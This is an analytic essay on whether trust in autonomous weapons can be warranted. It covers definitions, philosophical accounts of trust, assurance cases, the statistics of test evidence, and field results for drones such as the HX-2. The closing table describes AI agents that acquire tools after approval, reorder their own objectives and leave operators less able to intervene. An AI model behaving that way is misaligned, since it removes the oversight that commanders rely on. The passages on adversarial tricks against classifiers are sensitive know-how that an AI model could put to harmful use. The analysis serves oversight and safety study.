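# Routes to Trust in Autonomous Weapons and Where They Fall Short

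## What trusting an autonomous weapon would require

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and some drones in the war in Ukraine use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets on the ground. Whoever activates such a weapon gives up the chance to check the target just before the attack, and relies on the weapon to attack only what it should, perhaps in circumstances that nobody foresaw when engineers built and tested it.

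Engineers, officers and philosophers have proposed several ways to provide good grounds for that reliance. Some concern the weapon itself, such as testing, official certification, hard limits on what it can do, and explanations of its decisions. Others concern the people around it, including trained handlers, supervisors who can intervene, commanders who field the weapon in cautious stages, and outsiders who get to see how it works. Judging any of these proposals requires knowing what kind of trust the weapon calls for and what would count as good grounds for that trust.

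### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The most widely quoted definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". The full wording, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, also includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no further input to attack. The definition depends on what the operator still has to do, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

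The Phalanx gun on US warships is an old and fairly simple autonomous weapon. Its radar detects an object closing on the ship, and its computer compares the object's speed and course with fixed criteria. If the object meets them and the crew has set the gun to automatic, the gun fires without further human approval. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed ships and bases in this way against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators to handle, so long as the weapons did not select people as targets.

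Russia's V2U is a newer and much less settled case. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets even where jamming has cut the radio link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, states in one place that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but in another it calls the V2U fully autonomous. The V2U illustrates the problem of trust because outsiders know little about how it chooses between one vehicle and the next.

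Technical capacity does not determine the classification either. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The same drone would become an autonomous weapon if its owner dropped that step.

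The Phalanx and the V2U both meet the Pentagon's definition, but relying on one is very different from relying on the other. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), written by a roboticist and former US Navy fighter pilot, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones, which follow clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous sensor data. The Phalanx comes close to that description of an automated system, but a drone that sorts vehicles and people from camera images amid smoke, wreckage and camouflage does not.

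### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards something, while trustworthiness is a quality of the thing itself, and either can exist without the other. Tate (2021) proposes a three-part working definition of trustworthiness in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the US government. A system is trustworthy to the extent that, when people use it correctly, it dependably does its intended job well and dependably does nothing undesirable, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

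Trust in an autonomous system also depends on how people work with it. Tate gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs decisive action within seconds. The car may work exactly as designed, but people are very bad at watching a task in which they have no part, so the combination is not trustworthy. He also cites AI systems for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary clinical practice, where some patients fared worse. One explanation is that physicians behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If so, exercises may also be a poor guide to how people will use a weapon in combat.

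A weapon may be sound even though nobody has the evidence to show it. Tate remarks that early civil engineers often found it easier to build a bridge than to work out how much weight it would bear, and builders of AI systems are now in much the same position. Warranted trust is reliance backed by good evidence that the system will do what is needed in the conditions where people use it. An officer's trust is not warranted if he relies on a weapon only because it has not failed in three outings in good weather, even if he turns out to be right.

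Calibrated trust is a related idea that concerns the user more than the evidence. A user's trust is calibrated if it rises and falls with what the system can actually do. For example, it might be high over open desert and low in a town. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies of autonomous weapons, describes two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Some users accept the machine's decisions even when they are wrong, while others watch and override it so constantly that it is of no use to them. A crew might be well calibrated from long experience with one weapon but have no evidence to show a review board. The board might also have excellent test records that the crew has never seen.

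Soldiers may trust an autonomous weapon, or rely on it, without the weapon deserving trust. Surveys of soldiers' trust in machines measure only their attitudes. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) found American service members doubtful, on the whole, about teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal opponent. A version for the Modern War Institute reported that they expressed more trust when the machine was not used to kill, when humans supervised it and when it rarely misidentified a target. Those preferences are reasonable, but a force could raise such scores with a good briefing, without changing the weapon. Devitt (2018) notes that people routinely depend on online services that they do not trust and that do not deserve trust, because the benefits are hard to refuse.

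### Who has to trust the weapon

*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that military AI needs the trust of operators, commanders, political leaders and the public. The paper covers AI in command decisions generally, but the same groups would need to trust an autonomous weapon, and each needs to know something different.

A soldier beside an autonomous weapon needs to know what it is about to do, including whether it will recognise her if she comes back covered in mud and by another route. She also needs to know which places to keep out of and what signs show that the weapon has begun to go wrong. Test reports help only a little with this. Tate calls the aim for operators "appropriate reliance" and says that it depends on the design of the controls, training and familiarity as well as testing. In Britain, King's College London's *Trusted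 autonomous systems in defence* (2021) described trust in such systems among the armed forces as underdeveloped and research on the subject as thin.

A commander has to decide beforehand whether to use an autonomous weapon, and so needs to know how likely a wrongful engagement (an attack on a person or object that the weapon should not have attacked) is at that place and time, against that enemy. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, the philosopher David Danks says that Western militaries hold the person who deployed a weapon responsible for its failures, which gives that person a strong reason not to use it unless they really trust it.

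Members of the public can inspect almost nothing for themselves. In Tate's account, they want to believe that the weapon adds to national security within acceptable ethical limits, and they may be persuaded by things that have little to do with engineering. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. No regulator would have counted that as evidence. Opinion research by King's College London similarly found that public opposition to lethal autonomous systems drops considerably when the question describes a context and avoids the language of life and death. Because the weapon in the question is the same, the drop shows how easily the attitude changes but not whether it is well founded.

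*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) lists allies, along with defence personnel and the public, among those whose confidence a military needs. Because allies fight alongside that military, they need to know at least that its autonomous weapons will not fire on their troops, and on what terms they may share a battlefield with them.

Adversaries belong on the list too, because it matters to everyone that they can believe the weapon will not open fire unless someone has ordered it into action. They do not need to believe it is effective. Cools and Maathuis discuss first-strike instability. Fast, precise weapons that put no soldiers at risk make it tempting to attack first, and secrecy about them adds to the uncertainty. An opponent who cannot tell what such a weapon will do has a reason to destroy it early. Adversaries have the least access to evidence of all the parties, because whatever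 would reassure them might also help them defeat the weapon.

### Why soldiers may have no way to form that trust

The soldier has the most immediate need of these parties, and Roff and Danks argue in *Trust but Verify* (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2018) that she currently has no way to meet it. They mean a narrower class of weapon than the Pentagon does. Their slides for a talk on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, describe machines that recognise and respond to changes in context and make plans that extend beyond the immediate goal. They thought such machines would probably exist in the near future. Their argument does not cover the Phalanx.

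The argument starts from two kinds of trust. Reliability trust rests only on a system's predictable behaviour in known conditions: I know what it will do. Interpersonal trust rests on understanding what another values, believes and is disposed to do. I know why he acts as he does, and can therefore form some expectation about a situation that has never come up before. (The slides call the first kind thin and the second thick.)

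Reliability trust is enough for ordinary equipment. A soldier has to know that her rifle will fire when she pulls the trigger, but she can leave the question of why it fires to the armourer. Trusting her comrades is different, because battle changes quickly and no training can cover every situation. She relies on the man next to her to act sensibly in situations they never rehearsed, and she can do so because she knows what he cares about and how he tends to behave.

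An adaptive weapon can do new things even in familiar surroundings, so it lacks the predictability on which trust in equipment depends. Soldiers would therefore have to trust it more as they trust one another, by understanding its values, beliefs and dispositions. First, though, the weapon has no human beliefs or desires, and whatever takes their place, particularly in a machine that learns, may not match any idea soldiers have of reasons and motives. Second, in Roff and Danks's view, the current ways of buying weapons, training units and deploying them leave no room for such an understanding to develop. They therefore propose a specialist handler, joint training with the whole unit and a different acquisition process.

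They conclude from this that more autonomy brings less trust, at least in the near term. They call this a paradox, since one would expect a more capable machine to inspire more confidence. The capacity to adapt, which would help a weapon in an unforeseen situation, also makes its behaviour harder to predict. Unless the soldier's understanding of the machine grows along with its independence, she will trust each improved model less than the simpler one before it. Lushenko's finding that service members put more trust in supervised machines is consistent with this but hardly proves it, since the respondents may simply have disliked the idea of a machine that kills on its own.

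Trust in an autonomous weapon depends largely on which parts of its behavior must be predictable. In the Increment interview, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The officer who sends it in does not know how it will move through the room or whom it will classify as hostile, but only the second uncertainty need worry him much. Reliability trust might be enough if the robot could be counted on never to fire on a person with raised hands, even if it took a different path every time. However, people have observed that pattern only in the conditions they thought to test. Danks mentions that tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car classify it as a speed limit sign, and an enemy in war has every incentive to find an equivalent trick.

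Commanders can also avoid the paradox by using the weapon for a more limited task. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, flies over an area and attacks radar emitters. Commanders can restrict such a weapon to a narrow operating envelope, the stated places, times, targets and conditions it is approved for, and within that envelope reliability trust may be all they need. But they then can't send it anywhere they cannot describe in advance. Roff and Danks's argument applies most strongly to weapons that would move among soldiers and civilians for long periods, and least to weapons like the Harpy.

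### Whether an opaque weapon can earn trust

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Hamburg University of Technology, counts Roff and Danks among the writers who treat trust too simply. Instead of two kinds of trust, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) uses four dimensions identified by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words for trust and distrust. The question "Can I trust it?" combines all four: whether a person or thing is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up performance trust, and the last two make up moral trust.

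A weapon's performance and its ethics can conflict. Wood imagines a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them very consistently but takes no account of civilians nearby. It would perform well but act unethically. A second system holds back whenever the risk to bystanders is high, which makes its strikes less dependable but earns it more moral trust. Trust also depends on the mission. A peacekeeping force might find a highly lethal attack drone untrustworthy, while an army at war with an equal would welcome it.

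Wood then asks how many of the four kinds of trust a system could earn if nobody can follow its inner workings. If such an opaque system does what its designers intended across a very wide range of test conditions, it is capable, and the more conditions it passes, the more reliable we may call it. If it always chooses restraint when targets are unclear, we may reasonably call it ethical too, though the word is somewhat awkward here. Sincerity is doubtful, since it is hard to see what would make a machine sincere. Three out of four is still more than Roff and Danks's argument would lead one to expect. Wood adds that human beings are also opaque, yet we trust them in all four ways. In his view, trust grows out of familiarity, and an owner often trusts a dog more than an animal psychologist would.

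Wood's argument is a good answer to anyone who makes transparency a condition of trust. *Principles into Practice*, from the King's Centre for Military Ethics, for instance, describes transparency as crucial for interpersonal trust because it helps operators understand how the weapon reaches its decisions. Wood shows that people trust each other without such transparency, as when someone trusts a colleague without knowing how the colleague's mind works.

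Wood's argument is less effective as a reply to Roff and Danks. All three dimensions that he grants the opaque system come from observing its behavior in tests. "Ethical" here means that the system held back in the unclear cases testers gave it, but Roff and Danks say the soldier cannot know whether it would hold back in a case the testers never imagined. Wood concedes most of this, writing that novel environments will always be hard for AI systems and that familiarity must be combined with some technical knowledge to produce accurate predictions.

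The comparison with human opacity also overlooks the background we share with other people but not with machines. We judge how a stranger is likely to act from a lifetime among people who tire, fear and feel shame much as we do. An autonomous weapon will not panic, as Wood notes, but it may fail because of corrupted training data or electronic attack, and one fault may affect every weapon that runs the same software. Part of his reply is still useful, namely that reliability, capability and restraint need separate evidence, because a weapon may have plenty of one and little of another.

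### Trust or mere reliance

Some critics argue that nobody can trust a machine in the first place. As Balis and O'Neill explain this view, trust in the classical sense includes believing in the other's goodwill, and it makes the person who trusts vulnerable to betrayal. The critics hold that a drone has no goodwill or malice, so it can fail us but not betray us, and anyone who speaks of trusting it misunderstands what kind of thing it is. Balis and O'Neill also cite the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who makes the stronger claim that there is no need to trust AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and we can hold people to account when it fails.

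Balis and O'Neill adapt the word "trust" so that it requires only that a person has positive expectations of the system's behaviour, with no assumption about motives. Defining warranted trust as reliance on good evidence doesn't require a motive either, so the critics' point about the word can be conceded. Diplomats and lawyers already largely do without it. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that the idea of relying on trust in the system is almost absent from international talks on regulating these weapons, where delegates speak of human control.

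An officer who uses a weapon in a street where nobody has tested it needs grounds for expecting it to behave properly there, whether he says that he trusts it or merely relies on it. Accountability helps, because designers who expect to answer for failures will take more care, but it applies only after the wrong people have been killed. It also presupposes that someone could have known better, which again requires evidence about how the weapon would behave.

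Even if a machine can't have goodwill or sincerity, the people who made it, tested it and vouched for it can. Balis and O'Neill suggest that in mature uses of AI, we will usually trust the system and its provider together. A soldier who has never seen the test data is trusting the testers the way one person trusts another, and they can betray her.

### The assurance case

Tate proposes replacing loose talk about trust with assurance cases, which safety engineers have long used. An assurance case is a structured argument made up of claims about a system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. Most of the difficulty lies in the reasoning. Whoever makes the case has to state which people need to be confident of which claim, and how confident they need to be. In Tate's terms, a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to authorise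 its use in specified contexts. How much confidence is enough depends on what is at stake, so the case for flying a weapon on a test range can be far less thorough than the case for sending it to war.

Suppose a commander wants to send loitering munitions against air-defence radars on a plateau that civilians have left. Under Tate's definition of trustworthiness, the case has to support three claims about use on that plateau: that the munitions will find and hit the radars, that they will attack nothing else, and that their crews will launch them only under the approved conditions. Evidence for the second claim might be trials in which the munitions flew over lorries, ambulances and a civilian weather radar without attacking them. The reasoning would be that the plateau resembles the trial range closely enough for the results to apply there.

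Suppose some families return to their farms, or the enemy parks a radar beside a clinic. The trial results are still true, but the inference from the trials to the plateau no longer holds. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Because the case is written out, a reviewer can at least identify the inference that failed, which a score for overall trust would have hidden.

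Tate is optimistic about assurance cases, which he notes international standards bodies have already adopted for engineered systems and software. He thinks assured, trustworthy autonomous systems are within reach once people are clear about what they are asking for. But a well-organized assurance case can still contain a bad argument or make claims without evidence. In an assurance case, Roff and Danks's challenge would apply to the claim that the weapon will act acceptably in situations nobody has listed. A case for an adaptive weapon needs that claim or a substitute, such as a guarantee that the weapon will never meet such a situation. For evidence, militaries usually turn first to the weapon's test record.

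## Testing and the limits of test evidence

An army can learn most of what it needs to know about ordinary equipment by testing it. Testers can fire a new rifle thousands of times, count the stoppages and predict fairly well how often it will jam. An autonomous weapon also selects targets, and which ones it selects depends on surroundings that testers can reproduce only in part.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, which produces data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. An authority outside the test organisation usually decides whether to field the system, weighing need, cost and schedule as well as the evaluation.

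### From written requirements to a mock enemy

A drone might be designed to search a strip of countryside for armoured vehicles and attack them without human approval. Its written requirements might be to find 95 per cent of the armoured vehicles there and never to attack ambulances, tractors or friendly tanks. This wording limits what testing can show, because testers look for the failures covered by the requirements, which may not include attacking a tank whose crew has climbed out with their hands up. Testers also need what software engineers call an oracle, a means of telling correct behaviour from incorrect. A stopwatch can serve as the oracle for a time fuse, but checking that a drone attacks only lawful targets requires someone's legal judgement about each scene, and lawyers may disagree.

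Engineers next test components one at a time, including the motor, the fuse, the radio and the image classifier (the program that sorts objects in the camera's images into categories such as tanks and lorries). They cannot try every input, so they divide the possible inputs into groups that ought to produce the same behaviour, test a few from each group and concentrate on the borders between groups. This method suits a fuse better than a classifier, because a neural network may give different answers for two photographs that look alike to a person. A test on ten thousand labelled photographs shows how often the classifier errs on photographs of that kind, but not how well it will work on blurred frames from a camera on a vibrating wing.

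Simulation tests the drone's software in a computer model of its sensors, the terrain, the weather and the enemy. Runs cost little and endanger no one, so testers can stage rare or dangerous events, such as a school bus breaking down beside a column of tanks. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, write that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases before anyone can have statistical confidence in it. These runs only show how the software behaves in the modelled world.

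Live trials reveal faults that nobody modelled. In April 2026 a YFQ-42, a prototype uncrewed combat aircraft for the US Air Force, crashed because of a glitch in a newly designed autopilot, according to the manufacturer's president in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. But even live trials have artificial parts. When the same type of aircraft fired a missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, it fired at a digital target in secluded airspace, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). Such a firing shows that the missile leaves the bay safely, but very little about how the aircraft would tell an enemy from a non-enemy.

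In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the weapon against a mock enemy who hides, moves, jams radios and puts out decoys. This stage is closer to war than any earlier one, and it is the first to test the crew and the machine together. But the mock enemy has to follow safety rules and has only days to study the weapon, while a real enemy has months. Such tests also tie up troops, ranges and aircraft, so armed forces run few of them. Trials generally become fewer as they become more realistic.

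### How many clean trials it takes

A short calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. Let *p* be the chance that a weapon commits a wrongful engagement in any one trial. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse, with confidence *C*, need a run so long that a weapon that bad would rarely survive it:

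(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is ln 0.05, or about −3.0. For a wrongful-engagement rate below 1 in 1,000, the denominator is about −0.001, so testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 10,000 they need about 30,000. A good shortcut is to divide three by the target rate. If one trial fails, supporting the same claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials in total. Engineers would also want to fix the cause of the failure, and strictly speaking the repaired weapon would have no test record.

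The 95 per cent confidence level means that a weapon with a failure rate of *p* or worse would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It is not the probability that the weapon is safe. A trial counts only if the weapon could have gone wrong, so flights over an empty range add no evidence. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a force that flies 10,000 sorties should expect about ten wrongful attacks.

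Published trials fall far short of these numbers. United24 Media reported that the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing that uses AI to find targets, scored 17 hits in 17 launches at the Munster training area in October 2025. A drone that missed one time in six on average would still score 17 out of 17 in about one such trial in twenty.

In January 2026 a small drone over a snowy Swedish range detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. A standby pilot did not intervene. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that people had set the limits within which the drone chose, and *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that it relied on a map drawn by a human. The demonstration proved that such an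 attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because one success rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent.

### What war does to the calculation

The formula holds if the trials are independent, the weapon stays the same and the trials resemble the conditions of use.

Test flights are hard to make independent, even on a range. If a weapon flies 100 sorties over each of 30 sites and tends to do the same thing every time it flies over a given site, the later flights mostly repeat the first, and the 3,000 sorties provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 1 in 10, whereas 3,000 independent ones would rule out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors of this kind make testers too sure of their results even when the estimate is about right. In combat,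 drones that fly on the same day through the same smoke and past the same jammer will also tend to fail together.

The weapon also changes, often soon after testing. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox": armed forces buy platforms on a timescale of decades, but the software and AI models on board must change within days or hours. If an army refused to update its drones, its test results would still apply, but it would lose the drones to the enemy's next jammer. When engineers change the radio, they can sometimes argue that the change doesn't affect target recognition, and repeat only the radio tests. This argument is much weaker for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter values throughout the network.

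### When the battlefield differs from the training data

The third condition, that the trials resemble the conditions of use, also fails in war. This mismatch, called distribution shift, does most harm to weapons that learn from examples. Training adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels on a collection of images, and the network can rely on any pattern that helps produce those answers, even one that has nothing to do with vehicles. If most of the tanks stood on sand and most of the lorries on tarmac, the network may have partly learned to tell sand from tarmac. It will still score well on test images from the same collection.

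Browne and Bailey criticise the Pentagon's nine-step technology readiness scale. A system can reach step seven, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because a successful field demonstration covers only the weather, terrain and targets of that day. They give the examples of a vision system trained mostly on desert imagery that struggles in jungle, and a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage.

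The mixture of objects matters too, even if every object looks exactly as it did in training. In an invented example, a drone searches an area with 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets. Its classifier finds 19 of the targets (95 per cent) and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 980 objects (2 per cent). It has judged about 98 per cent of all the objects correctly, but about half of those it flagged are not lawful targets.

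In an armoured formation where 800 of the 1,000 objects are lawful targets, the same classifier flags 760 of the targets and 4 of the other objects, so about 1 flag in 190 is wrong. A test range stocked mainly with targets will therefore make a weapon look far more discriminating than it would be among farms and villages. To reduce the share of wrong flags in the first area to 1 in 20, engineers would have to cut the rate at which the classifier flags non-targets from 2 per cent to about 1 in 1,000. To demonstrate that rate, they would have to test it on some 3,000 independent non-targets without one false alarm.

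Designers can add a second check, such as a heat signature, before the weapon attacks something it has flagged. The second check helps most if it fails for different reasons from the first. If smoke degrades both, they will often be wrong at the same time.

### Enemies who look for the failures

The average failure rate from random trials is useful when failures occur at random, but not when an enemy can cause them. Suppose a drone goes wrong in 1 scene out of 10,000. Testers will probably never come across that scene, and a commander might accept the risk. But an enemy who discovers it can stage it on every road, and the drone will fail there nearly every time.

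*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that an enemy can manipulate an autonomous weapon by breaking into its software, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable behaviour. The report also describes an experiment on image classifiers that generally identified objects about as well as people did. When shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the classifiers identified these as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Testers who choose difficult images by their own sense of what is confusing would be unlikely to include such patterns.

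Armed forces can use red teams, their own mock attackers, to look for such tricks before the enemy does. Fixing the weaknesses they find improves the weapon. But a red team may find nothing because it lacked skill, time or knowledge of the weapon, and no formula converts that result into a failure rate. Many test methods come from civilian industries. Sofia and colleagues argue that these methods are proven in fields such as car manufacturing and energy, but that researchers still have to validate them in contested, adversarial conditions.

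### Why simulation cannot simply make up the numbers

Running thirty thousand live sorties is impractical for most weapons, but a computer may be able to simulate that many overnight. Simulated sorties are good evidence about the real weapon only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions. For example, the simulator may leave out dirt on the lenses, and its enemies follow a script that somebody wrote.

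The usual way to check a simulator is to fly some sorties for real, run the same sorties in the simulator and compare the results. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts the outcome of all 100 matched sorties. By the same formula, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it mispredicts fewer than 3 per cent of such sorties. That is a good result for a simulator, but the bound is far too loose to support a claimed wrongful-engagement rate of 1 in 1,000, and millions more simulated runs would not tighten it.

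Engineers can validate a simulation better where they can check parts of its model separately. They have measured airflow over wings for more than a century and can model it closely, but nobody has comparable measurements of how frightened civilians move under fire or what an enemy's next jammer will do. Simulation is most reliable for finding faults, because testers can check on a test range whether a simulated failure is real.

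### From the range to the front

Helsing's HX-2 drone allows an unusually direct comparison between trials and combat. The company reported hit rates at or near 100 per cent in trials in Germany, in Britain and with the British Army in Kenya. According to Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), internal data from the German defence ministry showed that the drone reached its target in 5 of 14 missions in Ukraine. According to the data, most of the failures resulted from technical problems, including unstable video and limits in target acquisition, and not from Russian countermeasures.

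Other accounts differ on the details. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, mentions take-off problems, missing AI components and jamming that cut the link to operators. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* adds that only a quarter of the drones took off in trials by one Ukrainian unit.

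Helsing replied that so few drones had flown at the front that any assessment was unreliable, and that lower hit rates in combat are normal. In a statement carried by Kyiv Post, it also said it was confident that test performance would translate to the battlefield, including under electronic warfare. Helsing is right that the sample is small. Five hits in 14 are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere between about 13 and 65 per cent, but not with the rates recorded on the test ranges. If the missions were independent, a drone with a true hit rate of 90 per cent would score five or fewer hits in 14 about once in a million such sets. Something must have differed between the test ranges and Ukraine, whether the conditions, the crews or the drones themselves.

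*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (DW, 2026) describes a mission near Pokrovsk that its reporter watched. The crew had picked the day for its weather. The motor failed at first because the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. After takeoff the sky clouded over, the pilot had difficulty navigating, and the crew gave up. On a later flight, in better weather, they hit a truck. Their commander said the drone could identify targets by itself but could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed. Tests on a range full of intact vehicles would be unlikely to reveal this limitation.

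The HX-2 has since done well on ranges again. It hit 15 of 17 targets in a Lithuanian exercise, and Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that it completed live-warhead trials in mid-November 2026. Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the German procurement office expects first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. These test results are evidence of how the current version performs on a range, but its performance at the front is still less certain.

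By contrast, the test record of a rival drone, the Virtus from the German company Stark, improved. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Virtus missed both its targets in an exercise in Kenya in 2025, and that one aircraft caught fire on impact after a battery malfunction. It missed twice more at Munster. By December, according to DroneXL (2026), the head of the German armed forces was citing hit probabilities above 90 per cent. Stark may have repaired the drone quickly, or the December tests may have been easier, but the hit rates alone are not enough to tell which.

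American companies have had failures too. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that Anduril's Altius drones crashed twice during tests in November 2025, once after nosediving 8,000 feet. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, in May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that these were isolated examples across hundreds of tests, and that test failures are a natural and intentional part of development.

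That fairly describes the purpose of testing, and Altius drones have since performed better. OECD's *AI-Enabled Altius-600M Drones Demonstrate Precision in Taiwan Military Tests, Prompting Chinese Sanctions* (2026) records a 100 per cent hit rate against targets at sea. But hundreds of tests on successive versions of a drone do not form a single test record for the version a soldier eventually launches.

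In all of these cases, the reported problem was that a machine failed to take off, stay in the air, respond to commands or hit its target. None of them shows how often an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong thing, and on the HX-2 flights that DW described, a pilot still confirmed each target. Wrongful attacks are also much harder to count than hits. If a drone strikes a farmer's lorry thirty kilometres behind enemy lines, its owners may record a successful attack on a supply vehicle. The difference between test-range and front-line performance is therefore well documented for hits but largely unmeasured for wrongful attacks.

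### Faults shared by every copy

A failure rate per drone also doesn't show whether the drones tend to fail at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful attack on a given day. The force will average one such attack per day whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, ten or more on the same day would be extraordinarily unlikely. If they all come from a single flaw in the shared software, there are no wrongful attacks on 999 days out of 1,000, and on the remaining day every drone attacks wrongly.

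Scharre bases his case about operational risk on the possibility that identical weapons will fail in the same way at the same time. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, because people err in different ways, but identical weapons may well do so. If they attack their own side, the result is what he calls mass fratricide. He therefore urges militaries to add up the damage that all the weapons of one type could do if they failed together.

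The harm also depends on how long a weapon can keep failing before someone can stop it. Scharre compares three weapons that might carry the same radar seeker. A test of the seeker would give the same error rate for all three. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong radars until it ran out of missiles.

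Testers miss shared flaws because these often appear only when certain conditions combine. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not revealed the problem, although everyone knew the date line existed. Scharre also cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, with more than 20 million lines, would still contain at least 2,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

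He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, accidents are inevitable over a long enough time, at a rate nobody can predict accurately. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Testing the seal and the pumps separately would not have revealed the connection.

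Scharre compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person's approval for every attack, and he grants that the autonomous ones might fail less often. Human armies also have shared errors, as when headquarters sends every unit the same wrong map. Engineers who find a flaw in an autonomous weapon can repair every copy at once, but the repair comes after the first failures, and a fast battle may leave no time for it.

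Buying from several suppliers reduces the danger, but each design then needs its own test record. Richard and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for systems built on the same few AI models. Politico reported that Germany planned to divide its drone purchases between Helsing and Stark partly to avoid depending on one company.

### What changes when the weapon is an agent

Richard and colleagues examined AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own tools and information, and remember what they have done. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO bodies. They then identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test, all of which agents weaken.

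| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can divide its behaviour into classes and sample them | It composes new sequences of actions as it goes |
| They can list its inputs in advance | It decides which sources to consult |
| It connects to a fixed set of tools and systems | It may gain tools and helper agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, so small differences grow |
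| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| Its objective stays fixed | It reorders its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents act on one another's unscripted messages |
| A human operator can keep it in check | Speed, opacity and delegation leave less time and understanding for intervention |

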